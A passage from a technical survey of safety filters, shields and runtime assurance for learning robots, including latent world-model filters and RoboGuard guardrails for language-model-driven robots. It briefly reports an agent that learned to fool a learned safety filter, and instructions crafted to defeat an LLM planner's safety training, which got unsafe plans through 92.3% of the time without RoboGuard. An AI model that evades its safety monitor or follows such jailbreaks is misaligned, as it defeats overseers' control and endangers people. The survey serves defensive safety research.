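The smaller figures are the sizes of the largest models in those experiments, not proven limits. Even a billion states can represent only nine variables with ten values each, and a seven-joint arm has at least fourteen variables. A shield for the arm would have to use a much simpler model, such as one that records only which region the hand is in. A separate controller would then handle the joints, and the guarantee would also depend on that controller.

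## Reinforcement learning under a shield

A shield or filter can be in place while a policy is still learning. This makes trial and error safe, but it also changes the experience the policy learns from. A policy that performs well with the filter may therefore be dangerous without it.

### Safe exploration

A new learner acts almost at random, so a robot without a shield would have many accidents before it learned to avoid them. A shield prevents those accidents from the first episode and can also speed up learning. In one of Carr and colleagues' test problems, a maze with hidden traps, an unshielded agent acting at random fell into a trap after about 12 steps on average. With a shield, the same agent survived and reached the exit after about 47 steps. Only the exit gave a positive reward, so the shielded learner had far more successes to learn from.

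The shield helped little in the earlier problem of reaching a door ahead of a faster robot. It raised a random agent's chance of reaching the door from about 1% to 8%, but barely improved the trained agent. The shield rarely restricted the agent's choices, and many of the collisions it ruled out were unlikely anyway.

### The credit problem

In masking, the shield lets the agent choose only from a list of allowed actions, so the agent always carries out the action it chose. Masking suits a robot with a few distinct moves. But the car approaching the wall can pick any acceleration between −1 and 1 m/s², so a filter for the car usually replaces an unsafe action after the policy proposes it.

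Suppose the policy proposes full acceleration and the filter brakes instead. The car slows down and the learner receives a reward, but it is unclear which action should get the credit. There are several options:

- Credit the proposed action. The policy learns that "accelerating" here makes the car slow down, which is true only while the filter is on.
- Credit the executed action. The policy learns what braking does, but nothing about the acceleration it proposed.
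- Credit the proposed action but subtract a penalty, so that the policy learns to avoid interventions.

Alshiekh and colleagues consider both giving an unsafe proposed action the ordinary reward and punishing it. They conclude that the shield has to stay on after training in either case. The ordinary reward does not discourage the policy from proposing unsafe actions, and punishment does not guarantee that it will stop.

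Replacing an unsafe action with the nearest safe one also makes different unsafe actions produce the same result. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem action aliasing. At a distance of 10 m and a speed of 4 m/s, the barrier filter described earlier (with α = 1) requires the car to brake at 0.5 m/s² or more, so it turns every proposed acceleration between −0.5 and 1 m/s² into −0.5. A policy that proposes −0.4 gets the same result as one that proposes full acceleration, so the learner can't tell that the first is almost right.

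Many algorithms improve a policy by calculating how a small change in its action would affect the return. If programmers build the filter into the policy, this calculation gives zero for any proposal between −0.5 and 1, and learning stalls there. If they treat the filter as part of the environment, a second network, the critic, has to learn the filter's effect from experience. Markgraf and colleagues found that aliasing does more harm when the filter is part of the policy.

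A penalty proportional to the correction restores the missing information. With a penalty of one point per m/s², the agent loses 0.1 points for proposing −0.4 m/s² and 1.5 for proposing full acceleration. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier work in which such penalties often worked better than a constant penalty or none, including in tests on real quadrotors. In a range of their own problems, building the filter into the policy, with suitable remedies, worked at least as well as treating it as part of the environment.

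### The first shielding experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shielded learning on four kinds of simulated problem. In two grid worlds, a robot had to visit coloured regions in order without hitting walls. One grid also had bombs, on which the robot could not stay for more than two steps, and the other had a moving opponent. The shields took at most two seconds to compute.

The agent could submit a ranking of up to three actions, and the shield carried out the first safe one. The agent then updated its estimates for the rejected actions as well as the executed one, so it learned more from each step. In the grid with the opponent, only the agent that ranked three actions and received no penalties found the best route. Penalties can therefore lead to worse routes, perhaps because they discourage an agent from exploring near the boundary, where the best route may lie.

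Performance results on the other problems were mixed. With a shield, a simulated car learned more quickly to drive round a block and never crashed, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. In a water tank whose valve had to stay in each position for at least three seconds, shielded and unshielded learners both found an optimal policy, but the shielded ones did so much sooner. In the Atari game *Seaquest*, the shield prevented violations of two rules about when a submarine may surface but did not change the score.

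These experiments show that a shield does not necessarily slow learning. They are weaker evidence that this holds for robots, because the problems were small and the grid-world shields used an exact model of the grid.

### Adding the shield before or after training

A team with a trained policy might prefer to add a shield just before deployment. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) compared this with training under the shield from the start. Hybrid systems combine continuous motion with sudden changes, as when a ball falls and then bounces. The five test problems included a bouncing ball, a voltage converter, an oil pump and a car that had to follow another as closely as possible without crashing.

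Agents trained under the shield performed better than agents shielded only afterwards. In the car-following problem, the costs were as follows, with lower costs being better:

| When the shield was added | How it chose among safe replacements | Cost | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training | At random | 11,371 | 13.5 |
| After training | To minimise interventions | 11,791 | 11.4 |
| After training | To minimise cost | 10,768 | 17.4 |
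| After training | By the agent's own preference | 11,493 | 14.6 |
| Before training | Not applicable | 6,912 | Not applicable |

Choosing better replacements lowered the cost by at most 5%, whereas training under the shield lowered it by 39%. An agent trained without the shield may build its whole strategy around actions that the shield later blocks. When the shield intervenes, the agent can end up in situations its strategy doesn't cover. An agent trained under the shield learns the best strategy that the shield allows.

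Brorholt and colleagues built their shields from sampled simulations, so the shields are not proven safe. They found no violations in the final test runs, which puts the probability of a safe run above 99.999% with 99% confidence. Agents without a shield had the lowest costs when the penalty for violations was small, but they broke the safety rules. Larger penalties reduced violations without ruling them out.

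*Learning When to Act* (2026) reports a similar benefit for policies that choose both an action and how long to wait before the next one. Longer waits reduce communication. Removing the runtime assurance and its penalty shortened the average wait from 0.385 to 0.266 s for a pendulum, and from 0.281 to 0.222 s for a quadrotor. The experiment removed both together, so it doesn't separate their effects.

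### When filtering costs nothing

As mentioned earlier, Oh and colleagues prove that a learner trained with a perfect filter can match the best safe policy. Their proof has four main premises:

1. Every episode starts in the largest safe set.
2. The dynamics, the rewards and the filter do not change over time, and the rewards are bounded.
3. The filter is perfect in the earlier sense.
4. The learning algorithm converges on ordinary Markov decision processes.

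The central step compares two equations. Let φ(s, a) be the action the robot carries out when the policy proposes a in state s. The best return from s with the filter on, V(s), satisfies

V(s) = max over all actions a of { R(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E[V(s′)] },

where s′ is the next state after the executed action. As a runs through all actions, φ(s, a) runs through exactly the safe ones, because the filter leaves safe actions alone and replaces every other action with a safe one. The equation is therefore the same as

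V(s) = max over safe actions b of { R(s, b) + γ E[V(s′)] },

which defines the best return of any policy that is always safe. Since γ is below 1, only one bounded function V satisfies the equation, so the two best returns are equal.

Real filters most often violate the third premise. If a filter is too cautious, φ(s, a) never outputs some safe actions, so the learner can reach only the best return the filter allows. A filter that sometimes lets an unsafe action through also loses the safety guarantee.

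A latched monitor breaks the premises less obviously, because its output depends on whether the backup is already in control, as well as on the robot's state and the proposed action. Including this information in the state given to the learner solves the problem. Alshiekh and colleagues likewise give the learner the shield's state in their convergence argument. A shield that changes as the robot discovers obstacles is harder to accommodate, because the rules of the learning problem change with it.

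The fourth premise is also hard to meet. Convergence proofs usually cover learners that store a separate value for each state and action, but most robot policies are neural networks. Even where the theorem applies, it describes only the performance at the end of learning and sets no bound on how long learning takes.

Oh and colleagues tested the approach on a simulated two-wheeled car with 40 or 72 sensor readings, too many to compute an exact safe set. They trained one network to estimate safety and another to act as a fallback controller, then built two filters from them. The first filter used only the safety estimate. The second simulated up to 100 steps of the fallback controller and accepted an action only if the car could come to a safe stop. They trained each method five times on each of two tasks, driving to a goal among pillars and circling quickly inside a walled square.

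The filter that simulated a stop allowed no violations in any run. The filter that relied on the estimate allowed some, though fewer than either unfiltered baseline had. Filtered learners matched or exceeded the baselines' final returns. On the circling task, the learner with the simulating filter also learned fastest and reached the highest return, probably because the filter prevented the many fast laps that would have ended in a collision with a wall.

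This is good evidence for training with a filter that is safe but imperfect. It doesn't test the theorem directly, since neither filter was perfect. The filter's predictions were also more accurate for a simulated car than they would be for a real one.

### Leaning on the filter

The theorem applies to the policy and filter together. In the equation for V, proposing full acceleration and having the filter brake has the same value as proposing to brake. A policy that is optimal with the filter can therefore drive into the wall if the filter is removed.

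Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, measured how often this happens. An ablation study removes parts of a system one at a time to see what each contributes. They trained 880 agents on a pendulum and on spacecraft docking in two and three dimensions, using two learning algorithms and several kinds of filter. They trained each combination ten times with different random numbers, then tested every agent with the filter on and off.

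In docking, the spacecraft had to obey a speed limit that became stricter as it approached its target. These are the results in two dimensions for agents trained with proximal policy optimisation and a switching filter with a precomputed safe set:

| Training | Success, filter on | Success, filter off | Steps corrected, filter on | Steps in violation, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no safety penalty | 60% | 47% | 269 | 132 |
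| No filter, penalty for violations | 67% | 68% | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Filter, no penalty | 85% | 83% | 242 | 155 |
| Filter, penalty for interventions | 88% | 89% | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Filter, credit to the executed action | 0% | 0% | 371 | 18 |

Hamilton and colleagues judge whether an agent depends on the filter by whether its return and success fall when the filter is off. By that measure, the agents trained with a filter and no penalty were independent, since they still docked 83% of the time, but they broke the speed limit on 155 of an average 230 steps. A penalty of 0.001 points per corrected step, compared with 1 point for docking, almost eliminated both interventions and violations.

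Crediting the executed action failed. The filter corrected almost every step, and with the filter off, every episode ended in a violation after about 18 steps. One likely reason is that this algorithm's updates assume the policy chose the recorded actions, which is false whenever the filter intervenes.

Dependence was more obvious with a filter that simulated its backup controller. In two-dimensional docking, turning the filter off cut success from 92% to 34% for agents trained without a penalty, and from 73% to 46% for agents trained with one. In three dimensions, agents trained with a penalty did equally well with the filter on or off. Results varied between training runs, so whether an agent became dependent was partly due to chance.

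On the pendulum, most agents trained with a filter no longer needed it. The reward already favoured keeping the pendulum upright, which was also the safety requirement. In docking, the ordinary reward did not include the speed limit. A policy seems much more likely to learn a constraint if breaking it lowers the reward, whether through the task or a penalty.

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that training with penalties for violations and no filter was the most reliable method overall, and that a filter with penalties is best when training itself has to be safe. The docking results for their other algorithm, soft actor-critic, are weak evidence either way, because its agents almost never docked in the table's filter results. The designers chose the rewards with proximal policy optimisation in mind.

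### Must the shield ever come off?

The filter doesn't have to be removed, and Oh and colleagues recommend deploying the same policy and filter together. If the filter is reliable and stays on, a policy that depends on it is as safe as one that doesn't.

The safety filter's reliability matters much more if the policy needs frequent corrections. Suppose each correction has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing because of a sensor or model error. An agent that needs 242 corrections per episode would then have a failure in about 2.4% of episodes, while one that needs 1.1 would have a failure in about 0.01%. Penalising interventions is therefore worthwhile even if the filter is never removed.

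There are also reasons to remove a shield. It may be too cautious, or the rule may cover events that are unfortunate but not dangerous. Carr and colleagues add that a policy without a shield may be easier to verify formally. They trained agents under a shield for 1,000 episodes and then either switched it off at once or applied it with a probability that gradually fell from one to zero. These are the average numbers of violations across six simulated problems:

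| Shield | During training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Never on | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Withdrawn gradually | 27 | 5 |

Removing the shield suddenly left the agents with many dangerous habits. Withdrawing it gradually let them experience the consequences of a few unsafe actions while the shield still blocked most others. The number of violations during training, 27, was low partly because the shield was still on some of the time, so the 5 afterwards are more impressive. Even so, 5 violations may be too many if each one is a collision with a person. Gradual withdrawal also requires real or simulated accidents during training, which the shield was meant to prevent.

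### Constraint or correction?

The effect of overrides on what a policy learns depends on the learning rule. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) analyses agents whose actions another mechanism may change. Q-learning estimates the value of an executed action as its reward plus the value of the best action in the next state, even if the filter would block that best action. If Q-learning converges, the resulting policy is therefore optimal for a world without the filter.

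Q-learning's usual convergence proof requires the learner to try every action in every state repeatedly. A shield that always blocks dangerous actions prevents this, so the learner's estimates for those actions may never improve on its initial guesses. The learned policy may therefore still depend on the shield to avoid a wall, even if the penalty for crashing is large enough that an optimal policy would avoid the wall unaided.

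A related method, Sarsa, uses the value of the next action instead of the value of the best action. Its estimates include the effects of future corrections if the next action is the one the robot carries out, but again leave out the filter's effects if it is the one the policy proposed.

Methods that try out whole policies and keep those with the highest return adapt fully to the filter. They can favour policies that steer towards states where the filter is less restrictive, or that propose unsafe actions the filter misses. Langlois and Everitt cite an agent that learned to fool a learned filter in this way. A filter proven safe for every possible proposal cannot be fooled like this, as long as its model is correct.

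None of these methods gives the policy an explicit rule it can apply to a new situation. A policy trained with penalties has at most learned which actions led to corrections in the situations encountered in training. Suppose the car's brakes lose half their strength, which doubles its stopping distance. A planner that has the formula for h can insert the new braking strength and slow down earlier on its next approach. The policy will keep proposing speeds that suited the old brakes, unless its inputs include braking strength and its training covered weak brakes.

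Switching the filter off does not distinguish these two kinds of controller, because both may behave safely while the constraint stays the same. A more informative test would change the constraint, give the controller the new value and record its first proposed actions before the filter has corrected any of them.

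## Safety boundaries learned from data and camera images

A robot arm lifting an open bag of sweets can spill them without colliding with anything. Nobody can write usable equations for how the soft bag folds and how the sweets slide inside it, so engineers have no model from which to derive a barrier function or compute a shield. Because anyone can recognise a spill in a photograph, researchers instead train neural networks on recorded successes and failures to estimate which states can still be kept safe.

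### Learning a safety value function

Some robots have a good simulator but too many state variables for a grid. A network can instead learn to approximate V, the smallest future safety margin in Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. Without disturbances, V satisfies

V(x) = min{ g(x), max_u V(f(x, u)) },

where g(x) is the present margin. A grid calculation starts from g, but a learner starts from an arbitrary guess and keeps correcting it, which can go wrong because the equation has many solutions. For example, if no margin is ever below −100, then V = −100 everywhere satisfies it, although that would mean every state leads to disaster.

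Discounting removes the false solutions:

V(x) = (1 − γ) g(x) + γ min{ g(x), max_u V(f(x, u)) }.

*λ-Reachability* (2026) credits this equation to Fisac and others (2019) and interprets γ as the probability that the episode continues another step. Each update multiplies the distance between any two guesses by at most γ, so the equation has only one solution.

Discounting also changes the answer slightly. Suppose the car is 7.5 m from the wall and moving at 4 m/s, so it needs 8 m to stop. With one-second steps and γ = 0.9, the equation gives V = 0.90, which wrongly classifies the state as safe. Raising γ to 0.99 gives V = −0.35, which correctly classifies it as unsafe. Designers therefore often raise γ towards 1 during training. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) instead proposes a discounted equation designed to keep the boundary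 between safe and unsafe states unchanged.

In practice, one network (the critic) estimates the value of each action, and another (the actor) learns to choose the action with the highest value. After training, the critic serves as the monitor and the actor as the backup controller, although nobody has verified either network.

A measured margin makes learning easier than a yes-or-no label does. Suppose the car stops 2 m from the wall on one attempt and 36 cm from it on the next, after two passes of full acceleration. From these distances, the learner can tell that the margin is shrinking and roughly when it will reach zero. If it received only +1 for "no collision" and −1 for "collision", both attempts would score +1, and it would have to crash to find the boundary.

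### Training against an adversary

Random disturbances in a simulator prepare a controller poorly for the worst case. Suppose the floor reduces the car's braking by a random amount between 0 and 0.1 m/s² at each control step. These reductions average about 0.05 m/s² over a stop, so a car traveling at 4 m/s almost always stops within 8.5 m. The learner would classify 8.6 m as a safe distance, but the car would need 8.9 m if the floor reduced its braking by 0.1 m/s² throughout the stop.

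ISAACS (Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac, 2023) replaces random disturbances with an adversary, a second policy that learns to cause failures. The two policies play the same game as in Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, and *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the discounted equation for that game. In the car example, the adversary would learn to weaken the brakes by the full 0.1 at every step.

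However, the adversary only approximates the worst case. If it never finds a harmful disturbance, the controller isn't trained against that disturbance and V is too high. Training may also cycle as each policy adapts to the other's latest behaviour. *MAGICS* (2024) accounts for how the networks' updates affect one another and proves that training converges locally to an equilibrium. This doesn't guarantee safety, because the adversary at a local equilibrium may still miss a worse disturbance.

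### Barrier functions from demonstrations

Engineers sometimes know the dynamics but have no formula for the safe set. For this case, *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (Robey, Hu and colleagues, 2020) describes how to fit a barrier function to safe trajectories from an expert, such as a human driver.

A function that satisfies the barrier inequality at all the recorded states could still violate it between them. A limit on how fast the function and the dynamics can change can rule this out. Suppose the margin by which the inequality holds changes by at most 2 per unit of distance, and every state in the set is within 0.1 units of a recorded one. If the margin is at least 0.2 at every recorded state, the inequality holds throughout the set. But the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the number of variables, as the number of points in a grid does.

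*Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations* (Lindemann, Robey and colleagues, 2021) extended the approach to robots that observe their state through measurements, and tested it with camera images in a driving simulator. The guarantee requires models of both the dynamics and the measurements, with bounds on their errors. Such models may be realistic for a car, but nobody has them for the bag of sweets.

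### A filter inside a world model

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built a filter without equations for either the dynamics or the failure set. Their latent safety filter uses a world model, which learns from recordings how a robot's actions change what its cameras show. Building the filter takes three steps:

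1. An encoder compresses the camera images into a list of numbers, called the latent state. A second network learns to predict the next latent state from the current one and the robot's action.
2. People label recorded images as failures or non-failures, and a classifier learns to give failures a negative score. This score replaces the margin g.
3. A reinforcement learner solves the discounted equation on futures predicted by the world model, usually called imagined futures. This step needs no further real spills.

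During operation, the filter allows a proposed action only if the latent state predicted for it has a value above a small threshold. Otherwise, the filter switches to the learned backup.

They first tested the filter on a simulated car steering round an obstacle, a problem small enough to compute the correct answer on a grid. The filter wrongly classified 0.3% of all states as safe and 2.1% as unsafe. The learned backup avoided the obstacle from 240 of 250 states from which a perfect controller would always avoid it.

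In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could push and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over. The baselines were the task policy alone, trained with a penalty for failures, and a filter that estimated the risk of a future failure. Each method had 50 trials:

| Method | Lifted the block safely | Knocked over a red block | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
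| No filter | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Risk filter, threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Risk filter, threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

In one recorded failure, the safety value became negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip. The failure classifier reacted only at step 28, after they had fallen. The filter can therefore detect some failures before they are visible, but one trial in five still failed.

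For the hardware test, a Franka arm had to pick up an open bag of Skittles. The world model learned from 1,300 recordings, of which 1,000 showed random movements, 150 showed safe grasps and 150 showed spills. The researchers deliberately trained a poor task policy on a sealed bag, so it learned to lift the bag by the wrong end. This policy spilled Skittles in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. Three of those 4 spills were a single Skittle. A good task policy spilled one Skittle in 15 runs, with or without the filter.

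The improvement is unlikely to be due to chance, since a difference this large would occur in only about 3% of such comparisons if the filter had no effect. But 15 runs are too few to estimate the remaining failure rate precisely, and it could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 55%.

### From labels to gradual corrections

The latent filter switches abruptly to its backup, which can stop a spill but also prevent the arm from lifting the bag. A barrier filter would correct the action gradually, but it needs values that show which of two actions is safer. A classifier trained on yes-or-no labels gives almost the same value to every safe state except those just before the boundary.

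Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, use the same labels but penalise abrupt changes in the classifier's score. They also train the critic on actions from the task policy, because a critic trained only on the backup's cautious actions evaluates other actions poorly. On a real arm, this raised the rate of safe task completion to 80%, from 38% with a switching filter.

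They also prove that, under certain conditions, a smooth margin produces a smooth value function. The proof gives only an upper limit on how steep the value function can be, so the evidence that a steep margin causes trouble comes from their examples.

### A failure missing from the training data

A latent filter can prevent only failures that its world model can predict. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy tested this by replaying a recorded movement known to cause a spill. The filter still prevented spills with Skittles bags of other colours and with a black cloth on the table. It failed with bags of Classic and Peanut M&M's, which were stiffer. The encoder probably recognised them as bags of sweets, but the prediction network had no data on how they moved.

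A world model can also make an unfamiliar danger look safe. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) describe a world model trained on data in which a simulated car never entered a forbidden rectangle. For actions that would drive the car into the rectangle, the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place elsewhere. A filter that relied on this prediction would allow those actions.

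Their remedy, UNISafe, trains several networks to predict the next latent state. Where data is plentiful the networks tend to agree, and where it is scarce they often differ. UNISafe measures their disagreement u and replaces the margin with

min{ g(z), κ(ε − u) },

where z is the latent state, ε is a threshold and κ is a positive constant. Too much disagreement therefore counts as a failure, and the backup learns to avoid unfamiliar situations as well as known dangers. If even the backup's action leads somewhere unfamiliar, an extended version stops the robot and asks for human help.

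In 1,000 simulated attempts to pull the middle block out of a stack, the failure rate was 41% without a filter, 30% with the original latent filter and 20% with UNISafe. The share of unfinished attempts rose from 1% with the original filter to 8% with UNISafe. A version trained only on successes failed in 28% of attempts, so training on examples of failure helped.

On a real robot arm, the researchers replayed 50 recorded movements that had each made a Jenga tower collapse. The tower still collapsed in 82% of runs with the original filter, but in 8% with UNISafe. This is strong evidence that UNISafe can block dangerous movements, though the test does not show whether the robot could still finish the game. UNISafe's advantage also depends on the amount of training data. In a simulated car problem, it was clearly more accurate than the original filter with 50 random training runs, but equally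 accurate with 500.

### A confident but wrong prediction

Several networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model on a simulated car and then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The networks' disagreement hardly changed inside the zone, so UNISafe did not react and the car hit an obstacle.

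After each step, Cao and Bansal's filter measures the world model's error by comparing the predicted latent state with the one that the encoder computes from the new camera image. It uses recent errors to set a radius around the next prediction, then searches within this radius for the latent state with the lowest safety value. If that value is too low, the backup takes over. In the slippery zone, the errors grew, the radius widened, and the filter steered the car away in time.

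They also tested the method on a Franka arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. Each of four filters ran on 20 recorded failures and 20 recorded successes under three conditions, for a total of 480 runs. When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, both UNISafe and the new filter prevented many failures. When the camera images arrived late, the best older filter prevented half as many failures as the new one.

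This method can react only after a prediction has gone wrong. Suppose the car coasts towards the wall at 4 m/s on a floor that halves its braking strength. Coasting doesn't use the brakes, so every prediction is correct and the radius shrinks. If the filter first brakes 8 m from the wall, the error appears at once, but the car now needs 16 m to stop and hits the wall at 2.8 m/s. Briefly testing the brakes farther from the wall would have revealed the problem in time.

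### Hazards missing from the latent state

Some dangers are not visible to an ordinary colour camera. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes an experiment in which a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax exceeded 72°C. A filter with only a colour camera failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials, while a filter that also had an infrared camera always lifted it. Kim and colleagues found that infrared images can help even if they are used only in training, although the resulting filter is more cautious.

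An encoder can also discard information about a clearly visible danger. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, simulated a ball moving through a maze with a randomly placed block. They made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one scene and dangerous in the other. A filter based on the world model's latent state did not distinguish the scenes in any pair. The world model had learned to predict its own next latent state, which it could apparently do well without recording the block.

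Adding safety labels to the world model's training helped little. A separate encoder trained only on safety labels worked much better, and its filter made the right decision about both scenes in 86% of pairs. With this filter, the planner reached 72% of reachable goals, as many as without a filter. It reached 39% with the filter based on the world model's own latent state.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

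Conformal prediction uses held-out examples to set a threshold with a known error rate. Mootz and colleagues scored 598 dangerous actions and set the threshold at the 11th-lowest score. Their filter blocks any action that scores at or above the threshold. If a new dangerous action comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 599 places in the combined ranking. The action gets through only if its score is among the lowest 11, which has a probability of 11 in 599, or 1.8%.

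This argument makes no assumptions about the dynamics or the quality of the network. Even a useless classifier can meet the limit, by refusing nearly everything. But the limit applies to dangerous actions on average, and the rate for a particular danger can be much higher:

| Latent state used by the filter | Dangerous actions accepted | Dangers caused by the block accepted | Safe actions refused |
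|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% |
| World model trained with safety labels | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% |
| Separate safety encoder | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% |

All three filters have the same 2% guarantee, and the small excesses over 2% are within sampling error. But the first filter accepts about one in seven of the dangers that only the camera can detect. The guarantee also applies only to a single decision, so the risk over a whole mission can be much higher.

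Conformal guarantees for other filters cover different quantities. UNISafe's guarantee limits how often the filter raises a false alarm by treating a familiar situation as unfamiliar. It does not guarantee a minimum rate of detecting new dangers. Seo and colleagues state that they provide no guarantee for the filter as a whole.

Cao and Bansal's theorem bounds how often the prediction error exceeds the radius. With the settings of their tomato experiment, it guarantees with at least 75% probability that this happens in at most 56% of the steps of a ten-second run. For a very long run, the bound falls only to 45%. The theorem is therefore very weak evidence of safety, and the hardware results are a much better reason to use the method.

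### Sampling compared with proof

Engineers can also test a learned safe set by drawing random starting states from it and running the backup controller from each. If 1,000 independent runs produce no failure, the failure probability is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. Confirming a much lower failure rate takes many more runs. Brorholt and colleagues reported a 99.999% chance of a safe run for their shields, with 99% confidence, which would take about 460,000 runs without a failure to confirm. *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023) applies sampling methods to reachable sets computed by neural networks.

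A proof covers every state and every proposed action, however rare. As long as the equations describe the real car, the formula for its stopping distance leaves no untested 0.3% in which it might crash. Sampling can work without equations, but a simulated sample is only as good as the simulator. In *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) separate formal guarantees from statistical and empirical evidence, and find little formal support for long, contact-heavy manipulation tasks. The method in *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) plans movements directly in a latent space, but its guarantees are also probabilistic.

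With statistical guarantees, engineers also lose one of the main advantages of runtime assurance, which is being able to replace the primary controller without repeating the safety analysis. Mootz and colleagues calibrated their filter on random actions and left extending it to a planner's actions for future work. A retrained policy may propose different dangerous actions, including more that the filter misses. Engineers would then have to collect new examples and calibrate the filter again.

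## Safety rules in words for robots run by language models

A latent filter can prevent a spill only after training on recorded spills. A household robot would face far more kinds of accident than anyone could stage and record, and many depend on what objects are rather than how they move. Carrying a full cup above a laptop is risky even if the cup touches nothing. A robot that hands someone a knife blade first may follow the same path as one that offers the handle. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, call this kind of common-sense requirement semantic safety. Their examples include keeping soft toys off hot stoves and not serving peanuts to someone with a nut allergy. *SafeRelBench* (2026), a benchmark for household robots, concentrates on relations between objects that make an otherwise valid action unsafe until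 the robot does something else first. In the cup example, the robot would first have to move the laptop.

Many robots now run on models that have learned something about such hazards. A large language model is a neural network trained on vast amounts of text, and a vision-language model also takes images. Either can act as a planner by choosing from a list of functions, such as goto(kitchen), which ordinary software then carries out. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction directly into motor commands. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 combines the two approaches. A reasoning model plans the steps and tracks progress while an action model moves the robot (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*).

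Sermanet and colleagues recall that in 2009 roboticists dismissed the idea of building Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics into a machine, because the laws were in English. Language models take English as input, so an engineer can now write a safety rule as a sentence. Researchers have tried several ways to make such rules limit what a robot's motors do.

### Rules in the prompt

The simplest way to give a robot's language model safety rules is to put them in front of every request. Sermanet and colleagues call such a list a robot constitution. They generated rules from photographs of homes and offices instead of writing them by hand. A vision-language model suggested a dangerous change to each scene, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator made the change. The vision-language model then wrote good and bad instructions for the new scene, together with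 a rule against the bad ones. It also varied the context, because gripping a chainsaw may be right for a demolition robot and wrong for a butler.

Rules written this way have gaps. A robot forbidden to injure humans could refuse to perform life-saving surgery. The researchers therefore had a language model invent a situation in which a rule gives the wrong result, amend the rule to cover it, and repeat. This raised one constitution's score from 68.7% to 80.6% on their ASIMOV benchmark.

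The benchmark tests whether a model agrees with people about which instructions are undesirable in a given situation. Its questions come from edited photographs, injury reports from about 100 American hospitals, and ethical dilemmas. A model could often answer the photograph questions from the text alone, so the researchers collected another 159 instructions that can be judged only by looking at the picture. For example, whether "place finger under this" is safe depends on the object shown.

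With the best constitution, the model's answers matched people's judgement 84.3% of the time, a higher rate than with human-written constitutions or none. Some of the mismatches are matters of taste, since "undesirable" covers more than danger. A good score shows only that the model recognises bad instructions in a test, but a robot also has to notice hazards in the middle of a task.

This method includes no formal check. The same model reads the rules, interprets the scene and decides whether they conflict. Sermanet and colleagues warn that a constitution alone is not enough. They propose a physically separate "safety brain" that would check every instruction on its way to the robot's body, but they did not build it. Even that module would apply the constitution by judgement, and it would need trustworthy camera images.

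A constitution still has advantages over relying on a model's common sense. People can read it, dispute it and change it for a hospital or a factory. It can also supply knowledge that a small model chosen for speed may lack. A longer constitution is more specific and leaves less to the model's own sense of right and wrong, but it is harder to review.

### From a sentence to a formula

RoboGuard, which Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, present, keeps the rules in words but checks the plan with temporal logic. It works in four steps:

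1. Before deployment, an engineer writes general rules, such as not harming anyone, and lists the robot's functions.
2. As the robot explores, mapping software builds a graph of places and objects, with links showing which places connect and where each object is.
3. A second language model, which never receives the user's instructions, applies each rule to the current graph and writes a formula. If region 2 contains a hazard, the formula might be G ¬goto(region_2), "never go to region 2". Software joins the formulas with "and".
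4. A checker turns the result into an automaton and runs the planner's proposed plan through it. A plan that satisfies the formula goes ahead. Otherwise the checker substitutes behaviour derived from the safety formula alone.

A proof shows that the plan leaving the checker in the fourth step satisfies the formula, whatever the planner proposes. But the third step depends on a model's judgement, and the second on the robot's perception. Ravichandran and colleagues therefore say the guarantee depends on how well the formula matches what the designer meant by "safe".

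The formula can change as the robot learns more. In one test, a real robot was instructed to find a person and collide with them. The map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard allowed the robot to explore. When a person appeared on the map, RoboGuard generated a new constraint and blocked the approach.

The simulated tests covered seven harmful behaviours, such as blocking an emergency exit, in ten phrasings and three kinds of environment. The highest rates come from instructions written deliberately to get past the planner's safety training. These are the shares of tests in which the planner's unsafe plan went through, except in the first row, which gives the share of safe tasks completed:

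| Instruction | Without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Safe task | 100% | 100% |
| Plain harmful request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Request written to defeat the planner's training | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| The same, adapted to RoboGuard's internal state | Not applicable | 5.2% |

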